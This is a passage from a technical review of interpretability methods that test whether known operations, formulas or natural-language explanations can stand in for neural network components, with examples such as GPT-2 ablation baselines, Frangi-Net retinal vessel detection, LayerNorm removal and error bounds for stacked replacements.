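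They also prove that no other uninformative replacement can have a lower expected loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the part always outputs a. Any replacement that carries no information about the current input amounts to drawing a at random, perhaps from a single value, so its expected loss is an average of values of g. That average cannot be lower than the smallest value, g(a*).

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling. The best constant has no information about the sentence either, so the rest of the damage must have come from spoofing. On this task, the replacement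 values caused most of the damage that would have been attributed to the missing component.

The best constant is also the strictest reference for a swap. If it gives a loss of 3.30 in the running example, R drops to 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40. An operation that ignores its input can do no better than the best constant, so a positive score on held-out data shows that the candidate makes some use of its input. With zero as the reference, a positive score doesn't show this, because an operation that always returns the mean would often get one too. Finding the best constant requires a separate fitting run for every part.

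### How much the choice can change a result

The choice of reference matters most when researchers replace nearly everything at once. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the same design as GPT-2 small and identified the components that contributed most to each prediction. In a removal test, he replaced those components and counted how often the prediction changed. In a keep-only test, he replaced everything else and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

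| Replacement | Removal: prediction changed | Keep-only: prediction survived |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

The removal test gives similar results each time, but the keep-only test gives 33% or 3% for the same components. Oskin explains why replacing the other components with zero gives the higher figure. The components' contributions to the predicted token's score largely cancel out, and the negative contributions typically total about 20 times the small positive sum that remains. Setting everything else to zero removes the negative contributions, which can leave the token with a higher score than in the intact model.

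Other work finds the same sensitivity in circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to do a task on their own. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits of 512 connections for completing code documentation, replacing everything outside them with the mean. They scored 0.92 in one Llama model and 0.00 in a larger one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to do slightly better on the kind of input they had come from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values were resampled, but in none when they were the mean. Replacing with zero removed the advantage, and reversed it in two models.

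Small samples can mislead just as badly. On 28 of Oskin's predictions, one method of choosing which components to keep preserved 54%, while a simpler method that kept the same number of components preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the simpler method did better, preserving 65% against 60%.

A single swap leaves most of the network running normally, so it is closer to the removal test. It is still worth comparing the candidate with several references. If it does better than replacing the part's output with zero, the mean or the best constant, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three is the right reference.

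### Rewriting a layer in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with English sentences. They chose the sixth layer's feedforward network, which processes each position in the text separately.

Single neurons in such a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. So Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder. This is a wider network that takes the same input as the feedforward network and learns to predict its output, with only a few units active at a time. An autoencoder rebuilds an output from that same output, whereas a transcoder computes it from the input and can therefore take the original network's place. Theirs had 32,768 units and computed

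f(x) = W2 · TopK(W1·x + b1) + Wskip·x + b2

W1 and b1 give every unit a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W2 turns the active units into an output. The Wskip term adds a linear function of the input, which improved the fit without making the units harder to interpret.

They then replaced the first half of the transcoder, the half that determines which units are active:

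1. A language model read passages that activated a unit and wrote a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common.
2. Llama 3 Instruct 8B, another language model, read the explanation and a new passage. It rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token should activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities that the model gave them.
3. They calibrated these predictions, kept the 32 highest and passed them to W2. The rest of Pythia ran as usual.

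Doing this for every unit on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions. The sentences explain only when each unit is active. An active unit's contribution still depends on the learned numbers in W2.

Pythia's original loss on these passages was 3.19 ± 0.09. The transcoder alone, without English explanations, raised it to the level of a version of Pythia that had seen a quarter of the training data. When explanations determined the activity of every unit, the loss matched a version that had seen only 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero did about the same damage, so the recovered loss against zero was close to 0. Replacing only some of the units didn't help much either. Replacing the units with the best explanations was slightly better than zeroing those units, and replacing randomly chosen units was worse than zeroing them.

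Calibration mattered a great deal because Llama's raw predictions were far too high. Using them damaged Pythia so much that it performed like a model with hardly any training. Paulo and Belrose adjusted each unit's predictions to match the distribution of its true activity. The average unit is active on about one token in a thousand, so this keeps roughly the highest thousandth of its predictions and sets the rest to zero. With only 10,000 predictions per unit, about ten stay above zero, which helps to explain why the correction was so sensitive to sample size. When they took the distribution of true activity from the test passages themselves, the swap did beat setting the units to zero, but this gave the replacement some information about the answers.

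The main problem was false activations. For any token, 32 units are active and 32,736 are not. Specificity is the share of inactive units that the predictor correctly marks as inactive. Even at 99% specificity, the predictor would produce more than 320 false activations per token, alongside at most 32 true ones. It would need a specificity of about 99.9% to produce no more false activations than true ones. The average was around 80%, or about 6,500 false activations per token. Calibration removed most of these, but also many of the true ones.

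An explanation has to be clear about when a unit is *not* active. The explanation "words about food" may describe every passage that activates a unit, but it is still useless if the unit responds only to "bread" after "garlic".

Writers of explanations usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most, which makes this worse. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on the network. They instead described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski". When they replaced neurons with predictions from these descriptions, the average recovered loss was 0.07, with the mean as the reference. Older methods scored about 0.02 or less.

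A newer approach trains the explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which one model describes a network's internal numbers in text and another rebuilds the numbers from that text. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training goes on, such explanations become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. A text can therefore become a better replacement part even as its explanation becomes less truthful.

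### Why a close fit can still do damage

Checking how closely the candidate reproduces the part's output is no substitute for the swap, because some errors affect later layers more than others. Suppose a part outputs two numbers. The first is 100 or −100, and later layers don't use it. The second is 1 or −1, and it determines the answer. An operation that gets the first number right and always returns 0 for the second reproduces 99.99% of the variance in the output, but the network's answers would be no better than chance. An operation that gets only the second number right would reproduce almost none of the variance, but the network's answers would stay the same.

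In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that real networks treat errors differently depending on their direction. In five of the seven language model families they examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. They calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. Along the directions in which the previous layer had written most, many responses were close to −1 and others were around 0.5.

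The next layer adds its response to the error, and that response depends on the error's direction. An error of size 1 disappears in a direction where the response is −1 and grows to 1.5 in one where it is 0.5. Two candidate replacements with equally large errors can therefore raise the loss by very different amounts.

The size of a replacement's error predicts the rise in loss better in some cases than in others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that some types of autoencoder gave a lower loss than others that fitted GPT-2 small's activations equally well. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the errors of autoencoders for a Gemma model into a part that a linear function could predict and a part that it couldn't. Each part contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. Error size may therefore be a decent guide when the errors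 come from the same kind of replacement, but it is probably less reliable for comparing a handwritten filter with a learned network, since the two are likely to make different kinds of error.

### What an average leaves out

The average rise in loss of 0.06 in the running example may be the same on every token, or it may come from a rise of 6 on 1% of them. A rise of 6 makes the right token about 400 times less probable. If those tokens are all names, or all closing brackets, the operation leaves out something specific that the original part does.

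Compressing a network also means replacing its parts with approximations. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Duan in which storing the weights of Gemma-2-2B less precisely damaged 18.7% of the model's active features, even though its perplexity improved.

The choice of summary can hide failures too. Paulo and Belrose reported medians because a few passages had extremely large changes in loss. A median is reasonable for comparing typical passages, but it would not change if the worst tenth of the passages became ten times worse. Oikarinen and Weng's formula instead adds up the absolute change in loss on every image, so improvements on some images cannot cancel damage on others. Publishing the whole distribution of changes avoids having to choose one summary.

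### When later parts make up for the damage

Swapping one part and freezing the rest fixes the other parts' weights, but not their outputs. Later parts receive different inputs, and sometimes their new outputs cancel some of the damage. *The Hydra Effect* described this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the correct next token's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but replacing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

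They found self-repair in models of many sizes and on ordinary text, but it was incomplete. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and not at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without it. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from a step that happens whether or not a head is removed, in which the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before calculating its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. Replacing a helpful head with zero could even raise the correct token's logit this way, which is another reason to be wary of using zero as the replacement.

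Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Many later neurons pushed against the verdict even when nobody had interfered with the model. As Ahmad and colleagues reduced the dose of the main neurons, the contribution of a typical later neuron changed in a nearly straight line:

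contribution = own + γλ

A later neuron with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 at the normal dose of 1, which weakens the verdict, and 1 at a dose of 0. Deleting the main neurons therefore raises its contribution by 3, because this removes opposition to the verdict that was already there. Someone who only deleted the main neurons might mistake the rise for a backup switching on. Of 81 later neurons and similar directions, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those had a negative slope.

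This is good evidence against a backup mechanism that turns on only after damage, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false verdicts at a single position in the text, and the relationship is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. They also found that the final division explained at most 4.5% of the effect, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found. The two results may not conflict, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

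Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues studied sentences like the one about Mary and John in six Pythia models. They knocked out enough of the heads that retrieve the right name that its lead over the wrong name would have fallen by 0.5 without self-repair, then measured how much it fell. In the model with 410 million parameters, later parts of the model restored about 0.55, so the lead grew slightly. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the lead fell by about 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model has much stronger heads that suppress the right name, and they suppress it less when the signal they act on gets weaker.

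They saw the same compensation when they made heads less accurate instead of removing them. In the smallest model, they rounded the weights of ten heads to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the lead fell by only 0.54, because later parts compensated for about two-thirds of the error. A candidate operation may therefore reproduce a part rather badly and still pass.

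The effect of this repair on recovered loss, R, depends on how regular the repair is. If later parts always repaired the same fraction of the damage, R would stay the same, because its numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines suggest that this could be roughly true in some cases. But if the repair is as uneven as Rushing and Nanda found, it may not help the candidate and the reference equally. And if later parts overcorrect, as in the smallest Pythia model, the reference replacement can lower the loss, which makes the denominator negative and R meaningless.

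A useful check is to repeat the swap while holding the outputs of later parts at their original values. Gupta and colleagues did this with selected heads to measure how much the heads' responses to the swap preserved the prediction. If the replacement does well when later parts can respond but badly when they can't, those parts are compensating for its errors.

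## Retraining around a known operation to find the weak step

Retraining lets the rest of a network adapt to a bad replacement, so results after retraining are poor evidence about the original network. But retraining can help an engineer find which step of a pipeline limits its performance.

If a pipeline of known operations performs worse than an ordinary network, an engineer can replace one step with a flexible learned network, called a wildcard network, and retrain the whole pipeline. If performance rises to the ordinary network's level, that step was probably the bottleneck, and the engineer can look for a known operation that works better there. Fu and colleagues did this in their 2019 study of blood vessels in the retina.

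### The Frangi filter and its trainable version

The Frangi filter gives every pixel of an image a score, called vesselness, which is high if the pixel lies on a dark tube. The score depends on how the brightness curves near the pixel. The brightness falls and then rises again across a dark vessel, so it curves strongly upwards in that direction, but it hardly changes along the vessel.

To measure this, the filter blurs the image slightly and computes three second derivatives at each pixel: Hxx, Hyy and Hxy. These give two eigenvalues, which are the curvatures in the directions where the brightness curves least and most:

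λ1, λ2 = ½ [Hxx + Hyy ± √((Hxx − Hyy)² + 4Hxy²)]

λ2 is whichever of the two is larger in size. The vesselness is

V = 0 if λ2 < 0, and otherwise

V = exp(−R² / 2β²) × (1 − exp(−S² / 2c²))

where R = |λ1| / |λ2| and S = √(λ1² + λ2²). R is near 0 for a tube and near 1 for a round spot, so the first factor lowers the score of spots. S measures how strongly the brightness curves at all, so the second factor lowers the score of flat background. The constants β and c determine how severe the two factors are. With β = 0.5 and c = 1, some made-up curvatures give these scores:

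| Place in the image | λ1 | λ2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark vessel | 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Dark round spot | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Nearly flat background | 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Bright vessel | 0 | −2 | 0 |

According to *Frangi-Net*, a blur of width σ gives the highest scores to vessels about 2.8σ wide. Fu and colleagues used eight blurs with σ from 0.5 to 4 pixels, which suit vessels about 1.4 to 11 pixels wide.

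The trainable version, also called Frangi-Net, turns each step of the filter into a layer. Blurring and taking derivatives together amount to a weighted sum over each pixel's neighbourhood. Training can adjust these weights as well as β and c, but the formulas for the eigenvalues and the vesselness stay fixed. Fu and colleagues added two small layers at the end to adjust the range of the scores, which brought the total to 6,525 trainable weights.

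Training gives Frangi-Net a lot of freedom for a known operation. The network starts as the textbook filter, but after training only its structure is certain, because its weighted sums no longer have to compute derivatives.

### Six pipelines

The ordinary network in the study was a U-Net with 111,536 weights and no built-in knowledge of vessels. A U-Net processes an image at coarser and coarser resolution to capture context, then returns to full resolution to mark the details.

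Fu and colleagues used DRIVE, a collection of 40 retinal photographs with hand-marked vessels. They trained on 16, used four to monitor training, and kept 20 for testing. Every pipeline received only the green channel, where vessels stand out best, after a standard correction for uneven lighting.

They trained each learned pipeline end to end, adjusting all its trainable weights together. The loss weighted vessel pixels in proportion to 1/d, where d is the vessel's width in pixels, so a pixel on a vessel one pixel wide counted ten times as much as one on a vessel ten pixels wide. A further term penalized large trainable weights.

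The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen vessel pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results on the test photographs:

| Preprocessing | Vessel detection | Trainable weights | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frangi filter, untrained | 0 | 0.748 | 0.9401 |
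| None | Frangi-Net | 6,525 | 0.781 | 0.9610 |
| None | U-Net | 111,536 | 0.810 | 0.9743 |
| U-Net | Frangi-Net | about 118,000 | 0.809 | 0.9743 |
| U-Net with similarity penalty | Frangi-Net | about 118,000 | 0.795 | 0.9703 |
| Guided filter | Frangi-Net | 9,575 | 0.805 | 0.9719 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.975 for the unpenalised combination of U-Net and Frangi-Net, but its table has 0.9743, exactly the same as for the U-Net alone.)

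Frangi-Net alone fell short of the U-Net by 0.0133. When Fu and colleagues put a second U-Net in front of it as a wildcard, the shortfall disappeared. They had reasoned that if the shortfall remained, Frangi-Net must be inadequate even with the best possible images. Because it disappeared, they concluded that the preprocessing had been the bottleneck. They then replaced the wildcard with a guided filter, a known method of cleaning up images, and kept 82% of the improvement. FAU's *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning*, from the same university in Erlangen, describe the procedure as a way of debugging a network.

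### Whether the wildcard did the work itself

A U-Net can find vessels on its own, which weakens this inference. The U-Net placed before Frangi-Net could turn the photograph into a clean image of the vessels as dark lines on a light background, and Frangi-Net would only have to trace them.

If someone replaced Frangi-Net with an operation that returns its input unchanged, the U-Net in front of it could still reach about 0.974. The same reasoning would then lead us to conclude that the preprocessing was the weak step, even though the detection step did nothing. The wildcard result therefore shows that Frangi-Net doesn't prevent good performance, but not that it contributes to it.

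Fu and colleagues also tried the wildcard in only one place. Replacing the vesselness formula with a wildcard might have restored performance too, in which case it would be misleading to single out the preprocessing as the weak step. Because the wildcard came first, it received all the information in the photograph, while a later one would have received only what the earlier steps passed on.

The similarity penalty addresses the worry that the U-Net was drawing the vessels itself. It adds to the loss one-tenth of the mean squared difference between the preprocessing network's input and output images, so erasing everything except the vessels raises the loss. Without the penalty, the U-Net had removed large patches of light and shade, such as the bright disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

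With the penalty, the AUC was 0.9703, which still closes 70% of the gap between Frangi-Net and the U-Net. This is fairly good evidence that Frangi-Net can do well on an image that still resembles a photograph.

The penalised pipeline closed only about half the gap in F1 score. It also found a smaller share of the vessel pixels than Frangi-Net alone, 77% against 80%. Part of the reason may be the cut-off between vessel and background, which Fu and colleagues chose using just four photographs. The cut-off affects F1 but not AUC.

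The penalty also allows the U-Net to do most of the vessel detection itself. The penalty averages over all pixels, and background pixels outnumber vessel pixels by about ten to one in photographs of this kind. If the U-Net recognises the vessels, darkens them and leaves the other pixels unchanged, the penalty stays small and the output looks much like the input.

### A guided filter with learned layers around it

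The guided filter is a standard way to remove noise from an image without blurring its edges. It takes an image p and a guidance image I, and computes each pixel of the output as

q_i = Σ_j W_ij(I) p_j

This is a weighted sum of the pixels in p, with weights that depend only on the guidance image. In the textbook use, two pixels on opposite sides of an edge in the guidance image contribute little to each other, so the edge stays sharp.

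In the retinal study, a five-layer convolutional network produced the guidance image from the photograph, and two more learned layers altered the photograph before it reached the filter. This preprocessing block has 3,050 trainable weights. Fu and colleagues therefore replaced a large learned component whose computation was unknown with a much smaller one that contains a known formula.

With the learned layers, the block brought out small vessels and removed slow changes in the background, much as the unpenalised U-Net had done. Fu and colleagues had expected it to smooth away noise and preserve edges. They explain that the formula doesn't force the weights W to form a smoothing filter. With the right guidance image, the weights can form a filter that keeps details of a certain size and removes the rest.

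So the pipeline doesn't remove noise and then detect vessels, although someone who knew only its AUC and the names of its steps would probably think it does. The study didn't test an ordinary convolutional network of 3,050 weights in the same place, so it is unclear whether the guided filter's formula helped or whether any small network would have done as well.

The trained preprocessing seems to be useful beyond the photographs it was trained on. FAU's lecture notes describe applying it, without further training, to images from optical coherence tomography angiography, a completely different technique for showing the vessels of the retina. Vessels became visible in what had looked like noise, and later measurements reportedly confirmed that they were in the right places.

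The study's strongest result is that a pipeline with less than 9% of the U-Net's weights came within 0.0024 of its AUC. Maier and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, though a test on 20 photographs could easily miss a small difference. A later network, *DBFU-Net*, reached a higher AUC than the U-Net, 0.9811 on DRIVE. The comparison is rough because Fu and colleagues left out a narrow border of each image, but the gap of 0.0092 between the pipeline and DBFU-Net is nearly as large as the 0.0109 that the guided filter added. Frangi-Net might be the bottleneck in a pipeline that aimed for 0.98.

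Fu and colleagues describe their work as converting a U-Net into known operations step by step, but they never removed a part from the trained U-Net. The U-Net they used for preprocessing was a separate network with a different purpose, and they trained every combination end to end. The experiment shows that cleaning up the image and then measuring vesselness is enough for the task, but the original U-Net may not divide the task that way.

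### A formula that outperformed the original

Fine-tuning tells us more when few weights can change. Tan and colleagues provide an example in the SymTorch paper, with the Lorenz system:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so two trajectories that start very close together soon separate. Tan and colleagues simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps, trained a network on the first half and tested it on the second. They gave the network ten random mixtures of x, y and z rather than the three values themselves.

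An encoder reduced the ten numbers to three with a linear function and an offset. A module with about 4,600 weights predicted how fast those three numbers were changing, and a decoder turned the prediction back into ten numbers. Tan and colleagues then used SymTorch to fit formulas to the middle module and put the formulas in its place. The formulas didn't match the Lorenz equations term by term, partly because the encoder had learned different coordinates from the ones those equations use.

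Next they fine-tuned the network for 200 passes over the data, with the formulas fixed. The decoder is calculated directly from the encoder, so only the encoder's 33 weights could change. The table gives the mean squared error on the second half of the trajectory.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Original network | 8.18 |
| Formulas swapped in, all else frozen | 15.65 |
| Formulas swapped in, encoder fine-tuned | 12.66 |

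The targets have a variance of about 8,631, so all three versions were very accurate. Fine-tuning removed 40% of the error that the swap had added.

On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the original module had learned a patchwork of rules that worked on its one training trajectory and failed elsewhere.

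As with Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula, the improvement is useful for prediction but is evidence against the formulas being a copy of the module, since an exact copy would have left every error unchanged. Fine-tuning can't explain the improvement, because the frozen version improved too.

The errors even put a lower limit on how far apart the predictions are. If two versions have root-mean-square errors of a and b on the same data, their predictions must differ by at least |a − b|, also as a root mean square. On the second half of the trajectory this gives

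√15.65 − √8.18 = 3.96 − 2.86 = 1.10

which is more than a third of the original network's own error. The formulas may still be a good approximation to what the module does near the training trajectory. And since chaos magnifies small errors, the large gap on new trajectories doesn't prove that the formulas and the module differ greatly at any single step.

### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Work on layer normalisation shows how much a network can change when researchers train it around a replacement. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. GPT-2 does this at every position in the text with

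LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and γ and b are learned constants. Dividing by σ makes this hard to analyse, because each part of the network affects σ and so affects how strongly the next layer receives every other part's output. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced σ with a fixed number, its average over some sample text. That leaves a simple linear operation.

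When Heimersheim replaced all the normalisation layers of GPT-2 small at once, the model never recovered, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number). When he replaced the layers a few at a time and fine-tuned the model along the way, it recovered from each jump in the loss. The process took about two hours on one GPU.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps without removing anything. These are the losses on held-out web text:

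| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | Fine-tuned, normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 |
| Medium | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 |
| Large | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 |
| XL | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 |

Compared with the originals, removing normalisation seems to have improved every model. The second copies show that the improvement came from the extra training. Against them, removal raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067, and fine-tuning for longer didn't close the gap. (Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 million parameters to 93 million.)

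Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling. This is reasonable if it means that a model of this kind can do nearly as well without normalisation. But it would be wrong to infer that the original GPT-2 depends little on it, since Heimersheim notes that the model doesn't work at all with fixed values of σ until it is fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning changed the rest of the network to suit the replacement. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that pushed the standard deviation of the final residual stream, σ, towards the same value at every position. If σ hardly varies, dividing by its average is almost the same as dividing by σ, so other layers now did part of the normalisation. In the normal versions of GPT-2 Medium, the vector for the first token grows to about 3,600. In the version without normalisation, it stayed between about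 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even in runs without the penalty.

GPT-2's confidence neurons, which use normalisation to adjust how sure the model is of its predictions, stopped working without it. Fixing any of the three main ones at its mean output changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but not in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

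Someone who studied only the fine-tuned model would conclude that these neurons do nothing, which is false of the original.

The averages also hid a rare but severe failure. On The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. The difference in means came from a very small number of passages on which the model was extremely overconfident.

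### Stitching together networks that have little in common

Researchers have studied this kind of compensation most closely in model stitching, which Hernandez and colleagues used to join two image networks. Researchers normally freeze both networks and train an adapter between them, called the stitch. They then use the accuracy of the combined network to measure how similar the two networks are. Most retrained swaps leave even more room for compensation because whole layers can change.

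Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a successful stitch can prove little. They successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into networks that recognise handwritten digits or photographs. Stitching also worked when they replaced the first network with clustered random noise.

Suppose every image of a 3 produces a random point from one cluster, and every image of a 7 produces a random point from another. These points contain no information about strokes or shapes, only about which digit the image shows. A stitching layer only has to move each cluster to the region that the later layers classify as that digit. By the same logic, a known operation that keeps the right answers distinguishable could pass a test that allows retraining, even if it has nothing else in common with the part it replaced.

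*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the related criticism that two networks can seem similar when stitched even if they solve the same task with different visual cues, such as shape in one and texture in the other. The paper attributes this to standard stitching ignoring invariances, the changes to an input that a network doesn't respond to. A test on ordinary images can't distinguish the two networks if shape and texture always indicate the same answer.

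As a remedy, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the stitch to match the internal values that the later layers normally receive, instead of training it on the correct answers. For a known operation, this means training the surrounding weights to reproduce the original network's internal values, which leaves those layers less room to learn a new way of doing the task.

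*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proposes stitching in both directions. A layer's input can always be stitched to its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch. Stitching the output back to the input may fail if the layer discards information that the task requires. If a replacement operation's output can be stitched to the original part's output but not the other way around, that would mean the operation passes on useful information that the original part discarded.

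Two-way stitching is also limited, because it compares only information about the task. The clusters of noise could pass the test in both directions, since the digit can be determined from either the noise or a good network's internal values.

### Controls for a retrained swap

The simplest precaution is to train as few weights as possible. An experimenter can first swap in the operation with all other weights frozen, then train only a linear adapter on either side of it, then the neighbouring layers, and finally the whole network, measuring performance at each stage. If a linear adapter is enough, the operation was probably close to the original, apart from a linear change in how its inputs and outputs are represented. If performance returns only when distant layers can change, retraining has probably produced a different way of doing the task.

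Fu and colleagues could have used the same approach in the retinal study by freezing the trained Frangi-Net, which scored 0.9610 by itself, and training only the preprocessing in front of it. Any improvement would then have come from better images, not from changes in Frangi-Net. The preprocessing might still have drawn the vessels itself, so the experiment would need a further control.

Limiting the number of training steps also helps, especially if the experimenter records how performance recovers over time. A network that recovers in 50 steps has had less opportunity to reorganise than one that takes 50,000. Fast recovery still doesn't rule out reorganisation, since Baroni and colleagues used only 300 to 800 steps, which was enough to make the confidence neurons useless.

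The most informative control is to give other versions of the network exactly the same retraining. One version should keep the original part, like the second copies of GPT-2. Another should have a wrong operation in its place, with as many adjustable constants as the candidate. If L_keep, L_wrong and L_cand are the losses after retraining with the original part, the wrong operation and the candidate, then

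(L_wrong − L_cand) / (L_wrong − L_keep)

is the retrained counterpart of recovered loss. For GPT-2 small, L_keep is 3.0126 and L_cand, the loss without normalisation, is 3.0797. Suppose that a wrong operation gave 3.75 after the same fine-tuning. The result would be 0.67 / 0.74, or about 0.91, and the choice of operation would clearly matter. If the wrong operation gave 3.10, the result would be only 0.23, and most of the recovery would be due to fine-tuning.

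An untrained network can provide a similar baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. The equivalent in a retrained swap is to put a frozen layer with random weights in place of the operation.

For the retinal pipeline, a good wrong operation to test with would be a version of Frangi-Net that scores round spots highly and tubes poorly. It could have the same number of weights and the same U-Net in front of it. If this pipeline still reached an AUC of 0.974, that would mean the U-Net can do the detection almost regardless of what follows it. A much lower AUC would mean the vesselness formula contributes to the detection.

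## Replacing many parts and how the errors add up

A single replacement covers only a small piece of a network, so explaining most of the network requires replacing many parts. Each replacement is likely to be slightly wrong, and its error passes through the later parts, where it can grow, shrink or cancel out other errors.

### A bound on the total error

Replacing every layer of the three-layer network f3(f2(f1(x))) with a candidate gives g3(g2(g1(x))). Suppose g1 and f1 differ by at most e1 when given the same input, and define e2 and e3 in the same way.

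The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. If f2 has a constant of 3, inputs that are 0.01 apart lead to outputs at most 0.03 apart. Write L2 and L3 for the constants of f2 and f3. The errors then build up as follows:

1. After the first layer, the two networks differ by at most e1.
2. f2 can stretch this difference to L2·e1, and g2 adds an error of its own. The difference is now at most L2·e1 + e2.
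3. f3 can stretch all of that by L3, and g3 adds its own error. The final difference is at most L3·L2·e1 + L3·e2 + e3.

The total error is at most the sum of each part's error times the Lipschitz constant of everything after it. The 2019 paper by Maier and colleagues proves this for any number of layers. It compares an ideal function with a network that approximates it, but the argument also works for replacing parts of a frozen network, with the original network as the ideal function.

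Suppose that L2 is 3, L3 is 2 and every candidate has an error of 0.01:

| Part | Error | Constant of everything after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.09. If the first candidate is an exact copy, it contributes 0 instead of 0.06, and the bound falls to 0.03.

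Each error in this sum must be the error on the inputs that the altered network produces. g2 receives its input from g1, so a formula fitted to recordings from the original network may be less accurate in use. *Layer-wise Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) splits the error the other way, for a small network that learns to copy a larger one layer by layer. It measures each layer's error on inputs from the original network, but the multipliers are then the Lipschitz constants of the copy's layers. When the replacements are formulas, these constants can be very large, and some formulas, such as 1/x near zero, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

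### When a known operation costs nothing

Maier and colleagues' expectation that a known operation will add little error holds in a frozen swap only if g1 is close to what the network computes. If someone replaces a sharpening layer with a blur, e1 might be 0.5, and the first term of the bound would be 3.

Making one candidate exact can increase the actual error even as it lowers the bound, because the bound covers only the worst case. Suppose the first candidate's error changes the output by +0.03, and the other two change it by −0.02 and −0.01, so the total change is zero. Making the first candidate exact lowers the bound from 0.09 to 0.03, but the errors no longer cancel and the output is off by −0.03.

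The bound also becomes very loose in deep networks. If each of 28 layers had a constant of 2, an error in the first layer could in principle grow by a factor of 2^27, or about 134 million. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find tighter bounds that don't depend on known operations.

Their 2019 analysis left out expected errors, which Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, took up. The new bound covers the average squared error and includes the number of training examples. An exact known operation still removes one term from the sum. (The new bound isn't necessarily tighter. With errors of 0.01 in the three-layer example, it allows a typical error of 0.127, because the proof uses a simple inequality that doubles some terms at every layer.)

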